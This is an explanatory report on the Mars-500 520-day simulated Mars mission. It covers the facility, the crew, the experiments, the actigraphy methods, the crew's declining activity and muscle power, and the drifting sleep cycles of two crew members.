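# Mars-500: How Six Men Behaved and Performed During a 520-Day Simulated Mars Mission

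## How the 520-day simulation was run and what was measured

Mars-500 was a research project in which volunteers lived sealed inside a mock spacecraft in Moscow and simulated a flight to Mars. In its longest run, the same six men stayed inside for 520 days, from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. The organisers wanted to know how a crew would cope, physically and mentally, with a mission far longer than the six months astronauts then usually spent on the International Space Station. A standard reference figure for a round trip to Mars with conventional engines is 520 days. According to *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014), the longest previous continuous stay in orbit was 437 days, and the longest previous simulation on the ground confined a crew of four for 240 days.

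All six men finished, but they reacted to the confinement very differently. Basner and colleagues found that only two showed neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress. Because all six were healthy, screened volunteers, this variation matters for choosing crews for long flights. It also matters for the more speculative question of whose brain to copy as an emulation (a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person would) if the copy is to deliberate for a long time in isolation.

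### Three confinements in one chamber

The Institute for Biomedical Problems (IBMP), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, developed and ran the project. The European Space Agency (ESA) participated extensively. The Moscow Times' *Mars500 Crew 'Lands' After 1 1/2 Years in Isolation* (2011) puts the cost at $15 million.

ESA's *Mars500 quick facts* lists three confinements, each with a crew of six. A 14-day run in November 2007 tested the building and the procedures. Four Russians and two Europeans then spent 105 days inside, from 31 March to 14 July 2009, while research teams tested their instruments. The 520-day run began in June 2010.

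The sealed part of the facility had a volume of 550 cubic metres, or about 92 for each man, though stores filled some of it. ESA's *The isolation facility* describes four connected modules. The men lived mainly in one that was 20 metres long and 3.6 metres wide, with a kitchen and dining room, a living room, the main control room, a toilet and six private cabins. Each cabin was about three square metres and had a bed, a desk, a chair and shelves. A 24-metre storage module held the food, an experimental greenhouse, a gym, a bathroom and a sauna. The medical module had two berths where a sick man could stay isolated from the others. The fourth module, the Mars lander, had three bunks. The simulated Martian surface beyond it was an unsealed hall of 1,200 cubic metres where men could walk in spacesuits.

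The chamber had no windows, and its air stayed at normal pressure. Video cameras covered the common rooms, leaving only the cabins and washing areas out of view. Mission control, the staff who directed the simulated flight, worked in the same building. Belavý, Gast and colleagues (2013) report in *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* that all food and other consumables were inside before the hatch closed. Data from their tests left the chamber on memory sticks through the rubbish disposal unit.

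### The crew

Russia selected three of the men, ESA two and China one. They were between 27 and 38 years old at the start, with an average age of 32. Three were engineers and three were physicians, and several had worked with cosmonauts or astronauts or had taken part in earlier space simulations. One served as commander, one as doctor, one as flight engineer and three as researchers. Each space agency did its own medical and psychological screening. The six began training together in February 2010, according to ESA's *Mars500*, so they already knew one another when the simulation began.

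### The simulated flight

The supplement to *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2013) has the most detailed timeline. The "spacecraft" left an orbital assembly station on day 13 and set course for Mars on day 21. On day 54 the organisers began to delay all messages between the crew and mission control, as the distance from Earth would on a real flight. The delay rose from eight seconds to a maximum of 12 minutes 16 seconds on day 351, when the crew was already on its way home. It ended on day 470, and the crew switched to voice communication. Other sources give different figures for the delay. ESA's overview and Belavý and colleagues give 20 minutes, and an ESA caption gives 40. *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500* (Gushin, Shved and colleagues, 2012) gives up to 12 minutes each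 way, but dates the delay to days 35 to 490. If 12 minutes 16 seconds is the one-way figure, as Gushin and colleagues' number suggests, a crew member who asked mission control a question on day 351 waited nearly 25 minutes for an answer, even if mission control replied instantly.

The stay at Mars lasted from day 244 to day 273. Three men moved into the lander, and the other three closed the hatch and stayed in the main craft. The landing was on day 255, and the landing party made three walks on the mock surface between days 257 and 265. They then went through a short quarantine and rejoined the others on day 270.

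Mission control also simulated a power emergency on day 181 and a communication fault on day 320 (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2014, *During the Long Way to Mars*). On day 327, the crew began a week-long drill in which they worked autonomously. The hatch opened on day 520.

The American team divides this period into four mission quarters of 130 days and compares them. The timeline makes those comparisons harder to interpret. Messages travelled without delay for the first 53 days and the last 50, so the two middle quarters differ from the outer ones in communication as well as in how long the crew had been confined. The second quarter ends on day 260, in the middle of the surface walks, so the busiest stretch of the flight is split between the second and third quarters.

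### Days and weeks inside

The crew kept a 24-hour clock and a week of five working days and two days off, except when mission control staged an emergency. According to the Basner supplement, a typical working day began at 8:00 with washing and breakfast, followed by a meeting at 9:30. The men then inspected the facility and prepared experiments until 11:30, and did operational work until lunch at 13:30. From 14:30 to 19:30 they carried out experiments and exercised. Supper and free time filled the evening, and the sleep period ran from 23:30 to 8:00.

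The men had some room to depart from this plan. They controlled the lighting and chose when to eat and exercise. ESA mentions a rotation of night shifts, which is not in the typical timetable. The exercise programme fixed the type and order of training, but Belavý and colleagues note that the men did not always do the requested amount. They also note that outside researchers never received detailed records of the training the men did. For their free time, the men had books, films, laptops and personal belongings. Their diet was almost the same as that on the International Space Station.

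### Ninety-one experiments on the same six people

Research teams ran 91 experiments during the 520 days: 34 in biochemistry, immunology and biology, 21 in psychology, 20 in physiology, 8 in microbiology and 8 in operations and technology. Most were Russian, while ESA supported 14% and other individual countries 16%. Some experiments required nothing from the crew. Some took measurements only three times, while others recorded continuously.

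The sleep researchers Mathias Basner and David Dinges led the University of Pennsylvania's study. It cost $800,000 and was the only American project attached to the simulation, according to Space.com's *Record 520-Day Mock Mars Mission Begins in Russia*. Both papers by Basner, Dinges and colleagues report its results. Several other teams also collected data relevant to behaviour. Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015), in *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, had the men carry small radio sensors that recorded who was near whom, and compared the readings with other teams' breakfast videos and questionnaires. *Correlation of etho-social and psycho-social data from “Mars-500” interplanetary simulation* adds monthly videos of group discussions and a colour-choice test meant to gauge anxiety. Wang and colleagues studied emotional judgement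 and hormones, Belavý and colleagues studied movement and muscle power, and Gushin and colleagues studied communication between the crew and mission control.

| Instrument | What it recorded | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist actigraph | Movement and light, and from movement the hours of activity, rest and sleep | Every minute; 98% of the expected data | Basner and colleagues |
| PVT-B, a three-minute reaction-time test, with video of the face | Sustained attention, sleepiness | Morning and evening of one day a week; 888 tests | Basner and colleagues |
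| Rating scales | Stress, tiredness, exhaustion, sleep quality, workload and others | Once or twice on one day a week | Basner and colleagues |
| Profile of Mood States, short form (37 adjectives) | Mood | Weekly; 444 forms | Basner and colleagues |
| Beck Depression Inventory, without its question on suicide | Depressive symptoms | Weekly; 444 forms | Basner and colleagues |
| Conflict questionnaire | Conflicts with crewmates or mission control | Weekly; 444 forms | Basner and colleagues |
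| Social Desirability Scale | Tendency to describe oneself too favourably | Once, before the start | Basner and colleagues |
| Proximity sensors | Time spent near each crewmate | Two days a week from day 15; 89 of 132 data sets complete | Johannes and colleagues |
| Breakfast video | Looks, touches and other interactions | Every other week | Johannes and colleagues |
| Companion questionnaire | Preferred partners for the next mission and the next holiday | Monthly | Johannes and colleagues |
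| Picture ratings and a 65-item mood form | Response to pleasant, neutral and unpleasant images; mood | 8 sessions, days 64 to 512 | Wang and colleagues |
| Blood samples | Cortisol, serotonin, dopamine, norepinephrine | 8 inside, 1 before, 1 after | Wang and colleagues |
| Belt accelerometer | Physical activity and walking | 13 periods of six days | Belavý and colleagues |
| Jump and hop tests | Leg power | 28 sessions inside, 1 before, 1 after | Belavý and colleagues |
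| Motivation questionnaire | Energy, confidence, openness to contact | 38 times inside, 2 before, 1 after | Belavý and colleagues |

So many projects in one chamber could interfere with one another, and the teams often could not check whether they had. Agreements between IBMP and its foreign partners kept investigators from knowing the full content of one another's work. On days 439 to 499, for example, an ESA experiment scheduled daily blue-light exposure for the men, which can shift the body clock. The Pennsylvania team, which studied sleep, did not know how closely the men had followed the schedule. It could only compare those 60 days with the previous 60, and found no significant difference in sleep or waking.

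The crew also did much of the data collection. For each of Belavý and colleagues' protocols, one man learned the procedure in advance, tested the others and then tested himself. Wang and colleagues relied on one crew member to remind the rest and gather the files, and on two with medical training to draw blood. There was almost no other way to collect the data in a sealed chamber, but it meant the subjects knew a good deal about what the researchers were measuring. Language is a smaller concern. The three Russians received the Pennsylvania questionnaires in Russian, and the other three received them in English. None of those three appears to have been a native English speaker, judging by the language versions Belavý and colleagues prepared for their own motivation test.

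### What the design left out

A chamber in Moscow cannot reproduce weightlessness or cosmic radiation, and Basner and colleagues note that the simulation also lacked a threat to life. An astronaut on the way to Mars cannot be brought home, whereas the six men had mission control a short walk away and emergency procedures that nobody had to use. The simulation therefore tested long confinement, monotony and restricted company, but gives little evidence of how the same men would have borne real danger. The crew was all male, so the results do not extend to mixed or all-female crews.

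There was also no control group, as Belavý and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the chamber took the same tests on the same schedule. If a man's scores changed over the 17 months, the cause may have been confinement, practice, or boredom with repeating the tests. This is less of a problem for comparisons between the men, since all six lived in the same chamber on nearly the same timetable.

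Those comparisons are limited more by how little was recorded about each man before he went in. Belavý and colleagues had four weeks for baseline measurements, though they first measured grip strength on day 21 of the isolation. Basner and colleagues at Pennsylvania had only two or three days of wrist recordings per man, taken between 8 and 16 days before the start, and no questionnaire on whether he was naturally a morning or an evening person. It is therefore hard to tell whether a man who slept badly during the isolation had already slept badly before it. After the isolation, the Pennsylvania team collected little beyond a debriefing interview, and it draws no conclusions about the men's psychological state before or after the confinement.

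### Consent, pay and anonymity

All six men gave written consent and could leave the study at any time. They were paid for taking part, but Basner and colleagues do not state how much. The freedom to leave distinguishes Mars-500 from both imprisonment and a real flight, which crew members cannot leave halfway. It also makes it somewhat more impressive that all six men completed the 520 days, although they had their pay, their careers and steady press attention as reasons to stay.

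The crew's names were public from the beginning. To keep the results confidential, the Pennsylvania team randomly assigned the men the letters a to f and reported no result by nationality, age, profession or role. With only six men, any one of those details could identify someone, and the results include depressive symptoms and failures of attention. This report therefore uses only the letters and does not guess whom they represent. Johannes and colleagues state that they use the same lettering, so a reader can connect one man's sleep results with those on the company he kept. Wang and colleagues also label the men by letter but do not say whether their scheme is the same, so readers cannot assume that their crew member E is the e of the other studies.

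## Less movement, more rest and more sleep

As the simulated flight went on, the six men spent less of each day moving and more of it resting or asleep. The main evidence comes from actigraphs, recording devices that each man wore on his non-dominant wrist. In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues call this pattern hypokinesis, meaning an unusually low amount of movement. The reliability of their figures depends on how well a device that registers only movement can detect sleep.

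### From wrist movement to hours of sleep

The actigraph contains a piezoelectric sensor, which produces a voltage when its acceleration changes. The device reads this voltage 32 times a second and compares each reading with a running baseline, which removes steady accelerations such as gravity. It records the largest difference from the baseline in each second, then adds up 60 seconds of these values to get the activity count for the minute, which it stores.

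Software sorts the minutes into active wakefulness, waking rest and sleep. A sleeper sometimes twitches and a waking man sometimes sits still, so the software also takes the neighbouring minutes into account. The manufacturer's full algorithm is proprietary, but Cheung, Leary and colleagues (2020), in *PSG Validation of minute-to-minute scoring for sleep and wake periods*, give a formula of the same kind:

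$$T = E_0 + 0.2\,(E_{-1} + E_{1}) + 0.04\,(E_{-2} + E_{2})$$

Here E₀ is the count for the minute being scored, E₋₁ and E₁ are the counts for the minutes just before and after it, and E₋₂ and E₂ are the counts one minute further away. The minute is scored as waking if the total T is above a chosen threshold, and as sleep otherwise. *Comparison and Validation of Actigraphy Algorithms Using a Large Community Dataset* (Panesar, Vichare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the manufacturer's own formula gives the neighbouring minutes the same weights and offers thresholds of 20, 40 and 80.

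If the threshold were 40, a minute with a single twitch of 30 counts in an otherwise motionless stretch would total 30 and be scored as sleep. A motionless minute between two minutes of 150 counts each would total 60 and be scored as waking. Basner and colleagues used the software's standard settings and do not explain how it separates waking rest from sleep. They checked the results and corrected obvious mistakes by hand, which affected less than 2.8% of the scoring.

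To check the method, the team used recordings from 22 healthy adults who each spent 15 days in a closed laboratory, with eight hours in bed every night. Across all participants, 115 days had both continuous observation and polysomnography, the standard laboratory test of sleep, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension. The actigraph correctly classified 97.0% of sleeping minutes, 96.2% of waking minutes and 96.4% of all minutes.

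That overall figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most waking minutes fall in the daytime, when people plainly move. During the eight hours in bed, the actigraph classified only 46.4% of waking minutes correctly and counted the rest as sleep. It therefore overestimated sleep by an average of 26.4 minutes a night (95% confidence interval 18.0 to 34.8). *Estimating sleep duration* (2023) gives the usual explanation, that people lie almost still while they try to fall asleep or get back to sleep.

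Other groups have found the same weakness. Cheung and colleagues tested the model that the Mars-500 crew wore on 21 sleep-clinic patients, and it detected 60.5% of their waking minutes during the night. Panesar and colleagues ran the manufacturer's formula on one night of data from each of 1,440 adults with an average age of 69, and it was correct about 80% of the time. Older people and sleep-clinic patients probably lie awake more than screened volunteers in their thirties do, so the Pennsylvania test is the better guide to the crew as a whole. It may overstate the device's accuracy for any crew member who often lay awake.

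The crew's average sleep over the whole simulation was 7.39 hours a day uncorrected, or 6.95 hours after subtracting the 26 minutes. Basner and colleagues report uncorrected figures throughout because the size of the correction is uncertain, and they see no reason to think the error changed over the 520 days. That assumption is the weakest step in their argument, because the error grows with the time a man spends lying awake, and the men rested more as the months passed. Some of the additional "sleep" late in the simulation may have been quiet waking. The fall in active waking is better supported than the split of the remaining hours between rest and sleep.

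### The course of the decline

The six actigraphs produced 4.396 million minutes of data. The men were actively awake for 63.8% of this time, asleep for 31.0% and resting while awake for 5.3%.

Between the first and last quarters of the mission, active waking fell by 7.0%, or 1.12 hours a day per man, which implies a drop from about 16 hours to just under 15. Sleep made up roughly half of the difference, rising by 8.4%, or 0.59 hours. Waking rest made up the other half, rising by 0.54 hours. This was a 50.4% increase because the men had initially rested for only about an hour a day. All three changes had P values below 0.0001. These values are based on hundreds of daily readings from the same six men, so they make day-to-day noise an unlikely cause but give little reason to expect the same changes in another crew.

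Basner and colleagues also state that the crew slept a combined 673 hours more in the second half of the simulation than in the first. That is 112 hours per man over 260 days, or about 26 minutes a day, the same size as the actigraph's nightly error. According to the individual totals in the paper's supplement, five men slept 16 to 53 minutes more a day in the second half, while crew member f slept less.

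Active waking dropped sharply during the first three months and then more slowly over the next 13. The intensity of the men's movement while awake followed a similar course, so they were up for fewer hours and moved less in those hours. Both measures rose steeply in the last 20 days.

Part of the early drop reflects an unusually busy start. In the first 40 days the men averaged less than 6.78 hours of sleep, the lowest figure for any 40-day period and close to what actigraphs have recorded for astronauts in orbit. Comparing the first quarter with the last therefore means comparing a busy period of short sleep with a settled routine. But sleep also increased significantly from the second quarter to the third and from the third to the fourth, long after the busy start. The only later interruption was in the 80 days up to and including the simulated Mars landing, when average sleep fell from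 7.33 to 7.13 hours and the men rated themselves more tired.

### Belt sensors and leg strength

Belavý and colleagues measured the same men's activity with a different instrument on a different part of the body, an accelerometer worn on the belt. It took 100 readings a second in three dimensions during each of the 13 sessions. From these readings, the team calculated how far and how fast each man walked, and what they call his "activity temperature", the average acceleration of his body's centre of mass over the day, with gravity removed. Standing up, sitting down and changing pace all raise it.

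Activity temperature fell progressively after the first session, which began on day 4 (P < 0.00001). This agrees with the wrist data and rules out the possibility that the men were only using their hands less. Walking changed much less. The men walked an average of 3.7 kilometres a day in the first session, and neither the later decline in distance (P = 0.07) nor the change in speed (P = 0.08) was statistically significant overall. They apparently still walked nearly as much, but got up, sat down and changed pace less often.

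The team also tested whether the men's muscles had weakened. In one test, each man squatted briefly and then jumped as high as he could from a platform that measured force. In another, he hopped ten times on one leg with his knee almost straight, which mainly works the calf. Jump power and hop force fell over the 520 days (P < 0.001), even after the team adjusted for changes in body weight. Grip strength did not change significantly. Bed rest and spaceflight also weaken the legs more than the arms.

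Gaffney, Fomina and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of long-term confinement and the efficacy of exercise countermeasures*, measured leg strength separately, every 35 days, on an exercise machine. The men's leg-press force declined at both speeds tested (P = 0.001 and P = 0.007), and one man finished 22% below his starting value. The size of the average loss depends on the baseline. Strength on day 520 was significantly lower than on day 35, but not significantly lower than on day 0. Gaffney and colleagues prefer the day 35 baseline because they think the men had lost some fitness just before the hatch closed. But strength had risen significantly by day 35, so starting there makes the loss look larger.

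Gaffney and colleagues found no loss of calf strength, but the hopping test in the other study showed a clear decline. In the strength test, the men pushed against a fixed resistance on a machine, whereas hopping also requires speed, balance and coordination. The men may have lost some explosive power but kept their static strength.

The timing only loosely supports the idea that the men grew weaker because they moved less. Most of the loss in jump power and hop force, relative to body weight, had appeared by about days 40 to 80, while activity went on declining for many months. Belavý and colleagues concede that this does not support a one-to-one relationship. The men also exercised on treadmills, bicycles, elastic bands and other equipment throughout most of the simulation, so the muscle loss occurred despite that training, although it is unclear how much of it they actually did. There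 may also have been metabolic effects. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* (2019), a study of a Chinese confinement experiment, attributes the Mars-500 crew's moderate insulin resistance in the second half of the simulation partly to weakened muscles and partly to isolation itself.

### Why the men moved less

Lighter work is the obvious explanation. The men rated their workload each week from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The table shows these ratings beside the crew's sleep and three other self-ratings, also from 0 to 100, that Basner and colleagues published in 2014.

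| Crew average | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (hours a day, uncorrected) | 7.12 | 7.23 | 7.50 | 7.71 |
| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |
| Physical exhaustion | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Tiredness | 23.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Vigour | 49.8 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

Workload fell by almost a quarter after the first 130 days and then stayed roughly level. This drop can explain much of the steep early decline in activity, but not the later rise in sleep, most of which came after workload had levelled off. Basner and colleagues also found that active waking fell, and rest and sleep rose, on days off as well as on working days. If fewer tasks were the only cause, the men's days off should have changed little.

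The exercise timetable doesn't explain why the men slept most in the last quarter either. Gaffney and colleagues list two breaks in training, from day 142 to 177 and from day 251 to 284. These may have lowered activity in the middle of the simulation, but neither fell in the last quarter.

Monotony fits the slow decline better, because it would build up over months and affect free days too. In their 2014 paper, Basner and colleagues treat it as a real problem and call for ways to relieve the boredom that comes with a low workload. But the evidence is indirect. The men did not rate their boredom on any of the weekly scales, so nobody can check whether the most bored were also the least active.

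The chamber was also dim. While the men were actively awake, the light reaching their wrists fell by 25.6%, from an average of 104.8 lux in the first quarter to 78.0 lux in the last. It was below 177 lux for 90% of their waking time, whereas daylight outdoors usually measures in the thousands. Dim light might have made the men less active, but lower activity could easily have led to dimmer light instead, since the men controlled the lamps and may have needed less light when they were doing less. The blue-light trial made no measurable difference to sleep or waking, and it does not show which explanation is right.

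Basner and colleagues suggest that privacy may also have contributed. A man who wanted to escape the cameras for long had to go to his small cabin, where there was little room to do anything but sit or lie down. This could explain why the men rested a good deal, but not by itself why they rested more and more, because the cameras were there from the first day. The men would also have had to want more privacy over time, which the actigraphs could not measure.

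Finally, the team compares the men's behaviour with torpor, which means lethargy in everyday English and, in biology, the lowered metabolism and body temperature of some mammals and birds. Some animals also sleep more in captivity or during the short days of winter. The comparison fits the wrist data well enough, but the study did not measure metabolism or body temperature, and the men's own ratings do not suggest lethargy. Vigour dipped in the second quarter and then recovered, while physical exhaustion declined. The crew's average speed on the weekly reaction test improved in the second half. Scores on Belavý and colleagues' motivation questionnaire rose slightly, though not significantly.

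The increase in sleep can also be read as an improvement. With the 26-minute correction, average sleep rose from about 6.7 hours a day in the first quarter to about 7.3 in the last. Regularly sleeping less than seven hours impairs attention, so the crew on average went from slightly too little sleep to enough. The decline in movement is therefore a better sign of trouble than the increase in sleep.

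### The recovery in the last 20 days

From day 500 onwards the men were awake for longer, moved more vigorously, and rested and slept less. Basner and colleagues compared these last days with the 60 days of the blue-light trial and with the 60 days before it, and found significant differences from both (P < 0.002 for the hours in each state). This comparison is important because the smooth curves in the paper could exaggerate a change at the very end of the record. The end of the blue-light trial on day 499 doesn't fully explain the change, since the men had also been less active before the trial began.

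Neither the scheduled workload nor the men's ratings of it rose in this period. Mission managers attributed the change to personal activities in anticipation of the hatch opening. The exercise programme is an unlikely cause because Belavý and colleagues date the last block of running to days 451 to 520, which includes most of the preceding 60 days as well as the final 20. The return of voice communication on day 470 is harder to rule out as a cause. Sleep and rest had stopped increasing about two months before the end, and easier contact with the outside may have helped start the reversal.

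The men became much more active within three weeks, which they could hardly have done if physical weakness had been keeping them still. This suggests that much of their hypokinesis came from having little reason to move. The questionnaires contain no evidence of a general loss of motivation. The men may have felt energetic and willing but moved little because nothing in the sealed chamber required them to.

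The recovery could have happened even if the men's muscles were impaired, because packing and moving about a small chamber require little strength. Effort may also have affected the muscle tests. Three days after the simulation ended, the men performed better on the jumping and hopping tests, and their motivation scores had risen. Belavý and colleagues accept that the two improvements may be connected, but they doubt that poor effort explains the decline during the confinement, because it should have weakened the men's grip as well as their jumps.

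An increase in activity halfway through the simulation also suggests that the men moved more when they had something to look forward to, though less clearly than the recovery does. The belt sensors showed that the men suddenly walked farther and faster at about day 280, just after the simulated departure from Mars. The landing had brought new tasks as well as something to look forward to, so their effects on activity cannot be separated. The last 20 days were the only period when the men's prospects changed while their workload stayed the same.

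## Two men whose sleep left the common schedule

The six men differed in when they slept as well as how much. Four slept once a night on a 24-hour cycle for the whole simulation. Crew member b drifted to a cycle of almost 25 hours, so his sleep kept shifting later, into the daytime and back into the night. Crew member a kept sleeping at night but also began sleeping during the day, for longer as the months passed. For about a fifth of the simulation, the sleep of one or the other was out of sync with the rest of the crew's.

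### How light sets the body clock

A cluster of cells in the brain acts as a clock for sleep, alertness, body temperature and hormones such as melatonin, which the body releases in the evening. The clock's natural period is the length of one cycle without outside cues. To measure it, researchers have volunteers live in dim light on days of 20 or 28 hours. The clock can't adjust to days that far from 24 hours, so it runs at close to its own pace. According to *Novel Approaches for Assessing Circadian Rhythmicity in Humans*, such experiments consistently give an average of about 24.2 hours, with little variation between people. The natural periods of the 45 people in *Circadian rhythms of European and African-Americans after a large delay of sleep* ranged from 23.66 to 24.75 hours.

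Most people nevertheless live on a 24-hour day, because light corrects the clock daily. Researchers call this entrainment. Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon (2024), in *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period*, describe the effect of light with a short equation:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \omega + B(t)\,R(\phi)$$

Here φ is the point the clock has reached in its cycle, ω is its natural speed, and B(t) is the strength of the light, which is zero in darkness. R(φ) is the clock's response to light at that point. Light slows the clock when R is negative and speeds it up when R is positive. The switch from slowing to speeding comes near the time when body temperature is lowest, usually late in the night. Light in the late evening and early night therefore delays the clock, and light in the morning advances it.

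A body clock with a period of 24.2 hours must shift a net 12 minutes earlier each day to keep to a 24-hour schedule. Someone who sits under lamps past midnight loses some of that shift, gets sleepy later the next night, and may then leave the lamps on even later.

The body clock's natural period may be somewhat longer than the usual figure of 24.15 hours, which comes from sighted people in the laboratory. Blind people whose clocks run without correction average 24.50 hours. Usmani and colleagues suggest that even dim laboratory light speeds up the sighted clock. If they are right, a 25-hour day is closer to normal than it appears.

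### Measuring the length of each man's day

Basner and colleagues converted each man's wrist recording into a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every minute of sleep and a zero for every minute awake, whether he was active or resting. They then calculated a periodogram, which measures how strongly a record repeats at each possible cycle length:

$$P(f) = \left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i f n}\right|^2$$

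In this formula, xₙ is the value for minute n, N is the number of minutes and f is the frequency in cycles per minute. The sum works like adding arrows on a dial that turns once every 1/f minutes. Each minute of sleep adds a small arrow pointing to its place on the dial. If the dial turns once every 24 hours and a man sleeps at the same time every night, the arrows point roughly the same way and add up to a long arrow. When his sleep drifts from that 24-hour schedule, the arrows spread around the dial and cancel out. His dominant period is the cycle length that gives the longest total arrow.

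The team analysed the data in 90-day windows, each starting ten days after the previous one, to follow changes over the simulation. A 24-hour rhythm repeats 90 times in 90 days. Rhythms that repeat 88, 87 or 86 times have periods of 24.55, 24.83 and 25.12 hours. These periods are about 17 minutes apart, which is too coarse to identify a value such as 24.98 hours. The team therefore fitted a curve through the highest point of the periodogram and its two neighbours, and took the peak of the curve as the period.

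### Crew member b's 25-hour day

Crew member b's dominant period over the whole simulation was 24.98 hours. His sleep came about 59 minutes later in each cycle and returned to the same clock time after about 24.5 cycles, or 25.5 ordinary days. Over the 520 days, he went through about 500 cycles of sleep and waking, about 20 fewer than his crewmates.

The drift also became faster. His period lengthened from 24.72 to 25.06 hours across the mission quarters, so a full trip around the clock took just under 24 days instead of about 34. He took nearly two weeks to go from being in step with the others to being completely out of step, and as long again to return, so his night fell in the middle of their day only about once every 25 days. Scientific American's *What a fake Mars mission says about our own sleep habits* incorrectly reported that this happened every two weeks.

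The periodogram also had a smaller peak for b at exactly 24 hours. Basner and colleagues attribute it to breakfast, which he attended every morning between 8:00 and 10:00. On many days this must have meant getting up in the middle of his own night or staying up past his bedtime. The 500 cycles therefore describe the rhythm of his sleep, not the number of times he slept without interruption.

The drift did not shorten his sleep overall. He averaged 7.55 hours per 24 hours according to the uncorrected wrist data, slightly more than the crew's average. He slept for more than ten hours on 12.6% of days, and crewmember a did so on 12.2%, compared with an average of 1.7% for the other four.

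### Crew member a's second sleep

Crew member a always had his main sleep at night, so his dominant period remained 24 hours. But he also slept during the day, and this sleep increased by 50.8% in the second half of the simulation. Basner and colleagues describe this change as a displacement of sleep from night to day and suggest that crew member a, like b, may have had trouble staying entrained.

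The evidence for this is much weaker for crewmember a than for crewmember b. The supplementary sleep totals show that a slept about 45 minutes a day more in the second half than in the first, so the added daytime sleep more than made up for any loss at night. By the last quarter he was averaging 8.61 hours a day, more than anyone else. A man with a light workload, a private cabin and free evenings could have slept like this simply because he enjoyed napping. Some of the increase may also have been quiet rest scored as sleep.

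### The first month

Basner and colleagues argue that both men's sleep began to shift early. They report that in the first month each man fell asleep later than on the two or three nights recorded before the simulation, by an average of 1 hour 59 minutes for a and 3 hours 22 minutes for b. The table gives averages calculated from the nightly and weekly times in their supplement.

| Crew member | Before the simulation | Week 1 | Week 4 | Average, weeks 1–4 | Change (hours:minutes) |
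|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 22:54 | 00:42 | 01:16 | 00:53 | +1:59 |
| b | 01:26 | 02:30 | 05:12 | 03:46 | +2:20 |
| c | 02:01 | 00:31 | 01:18 | 00:55 | −1:06 |
| d | 23:19 | 00:01 | 00:07 | 00:02 | +0:43 |
| e | 00:06 | 01:46 | 01:21 | 01:35 | +1:29 |
| f | 01:29 | 01:24 | 01:09 | 01:04 | −0:25 |

Crew member a's times match the published delay, but crew member b's give a delay of 2 hours 20 minutes, an hour less than the paper states. The contrast with the other four men is also less clear than the paper suggests. The paper says they fell asleep at about the same time as before the simulation or earlier, but crew member e fell asleep about an hour and a half later. Crew member a had been the earliest sleeper of the six, and his two-hour delay moved him closer to the others' schedule. In the first month, only crew member b fell asleep at an unusual hour for the crew.

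Even for b, the near-25-hour cycle became dominant only after the first quarter, according to the supplement. His average time of falling asleep moved later by 54 minutes a week, whereas a steady cycle of 24.98 hours would have moved it by nearly seven hours. His bedtime seems to have drifted into the early morning over some weeks before his sleep stopped following the 24-hour day. An attentive mission control could have noticed the problem while he was still only going to bed late.

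### Hours out of step with the crew

To measure how far the men's schedules diverged, Basner and colleagues compared all six recordings minute by minute and counted the time each man was the only one asleep or the only one awake. For crew members a and b together, this came to 2,498 hours, or 20.1% of the simulation. Crew member b accounted for 1,959 of these hours, an average of 3.8 a day. Crew member a accounted for the other 539, about one hour a day, which is roughly what a regular afternoon nap would produce.

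The counting rule leaves out any minutes when a napped while b was also asleep, even though only four men were awake, which makes the total too low. It also makes the total too high by including minutes when the last man to go to bed or the first to get up was awake alone. If the men did work rotating night shifts, some of the solitary waking hours were duty. The total is best read as a rough measure of b's isolation from the common schedule, with a smaller contribution from a.

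Basner and colleagues call this divergence a potential challenge for coordinating a crew, but they do not describe any task that failed because of it. The men did notice it, and ESA's *Choosing the right people to go to Mars* quotes one of them recalling "an issue with sleeping patterns getting out of phase". A small crew may even benefit from having someone awake at night if it can plan for this. Planning around crewmember b would have required tracking his cycle, because his waking hours changed every day.

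### Lighting, free choice or biology

Poor lighting is a plausible cause. The men's wrist sensors recorded 412 lux or more for only 1% of their waking time, and the fluorescent lamps gave off little of the blue light that acts most strongly on the body clock. Weak light by day leaves the clock more affected by evening light, according to a mathematical model by Papatsimpa, Schlangen and colleagues (2021). *The interindividual variability of sleep timing and circadian phase in humans* simulated 200 people whose clocks had natural periods averaging 24.15 hours, and gave them 200 lux at the eye by day. With 10 lux in the evening, the timing of their clocks varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.4 hours. With 35 lux the standard deviation rose to 1.33 hours, and with 50 lux, 45% of them could no longer keep to a 24-hour day.

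The crew's daytime light was dimmer than the light assumed in the model, although readings at the wrist and at the eye are not strictly comparable. Five of the six men still kept a 24-hour cycle, so dim light alone cannot explain why crew member b did not. Very weak light can be enough to hold people to 24 hours when they keep a regular schedule. Usmani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 24-hour light cycle of about 1.5 lux entrained sighted people who had to sleep and wake at fixed times.

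The Mars-500 crew controlled its own lamps and could depart from the timetable. According to ESA, the men relied on their watches and on crewmates waking them to know when to sleep and get up. Crew member b cannot have lost track of the time, since his actigraph displayed it and he appeared at breakfast every day. But he stayed up later than the others, and his sensor recorded light at hours when light delays the body clock. This began in the first 30 days. The light may have both caused his late nights and resulted from them, since a man awake at 3:00 usually has a lamp on, and the two could easily have reinforced each other.

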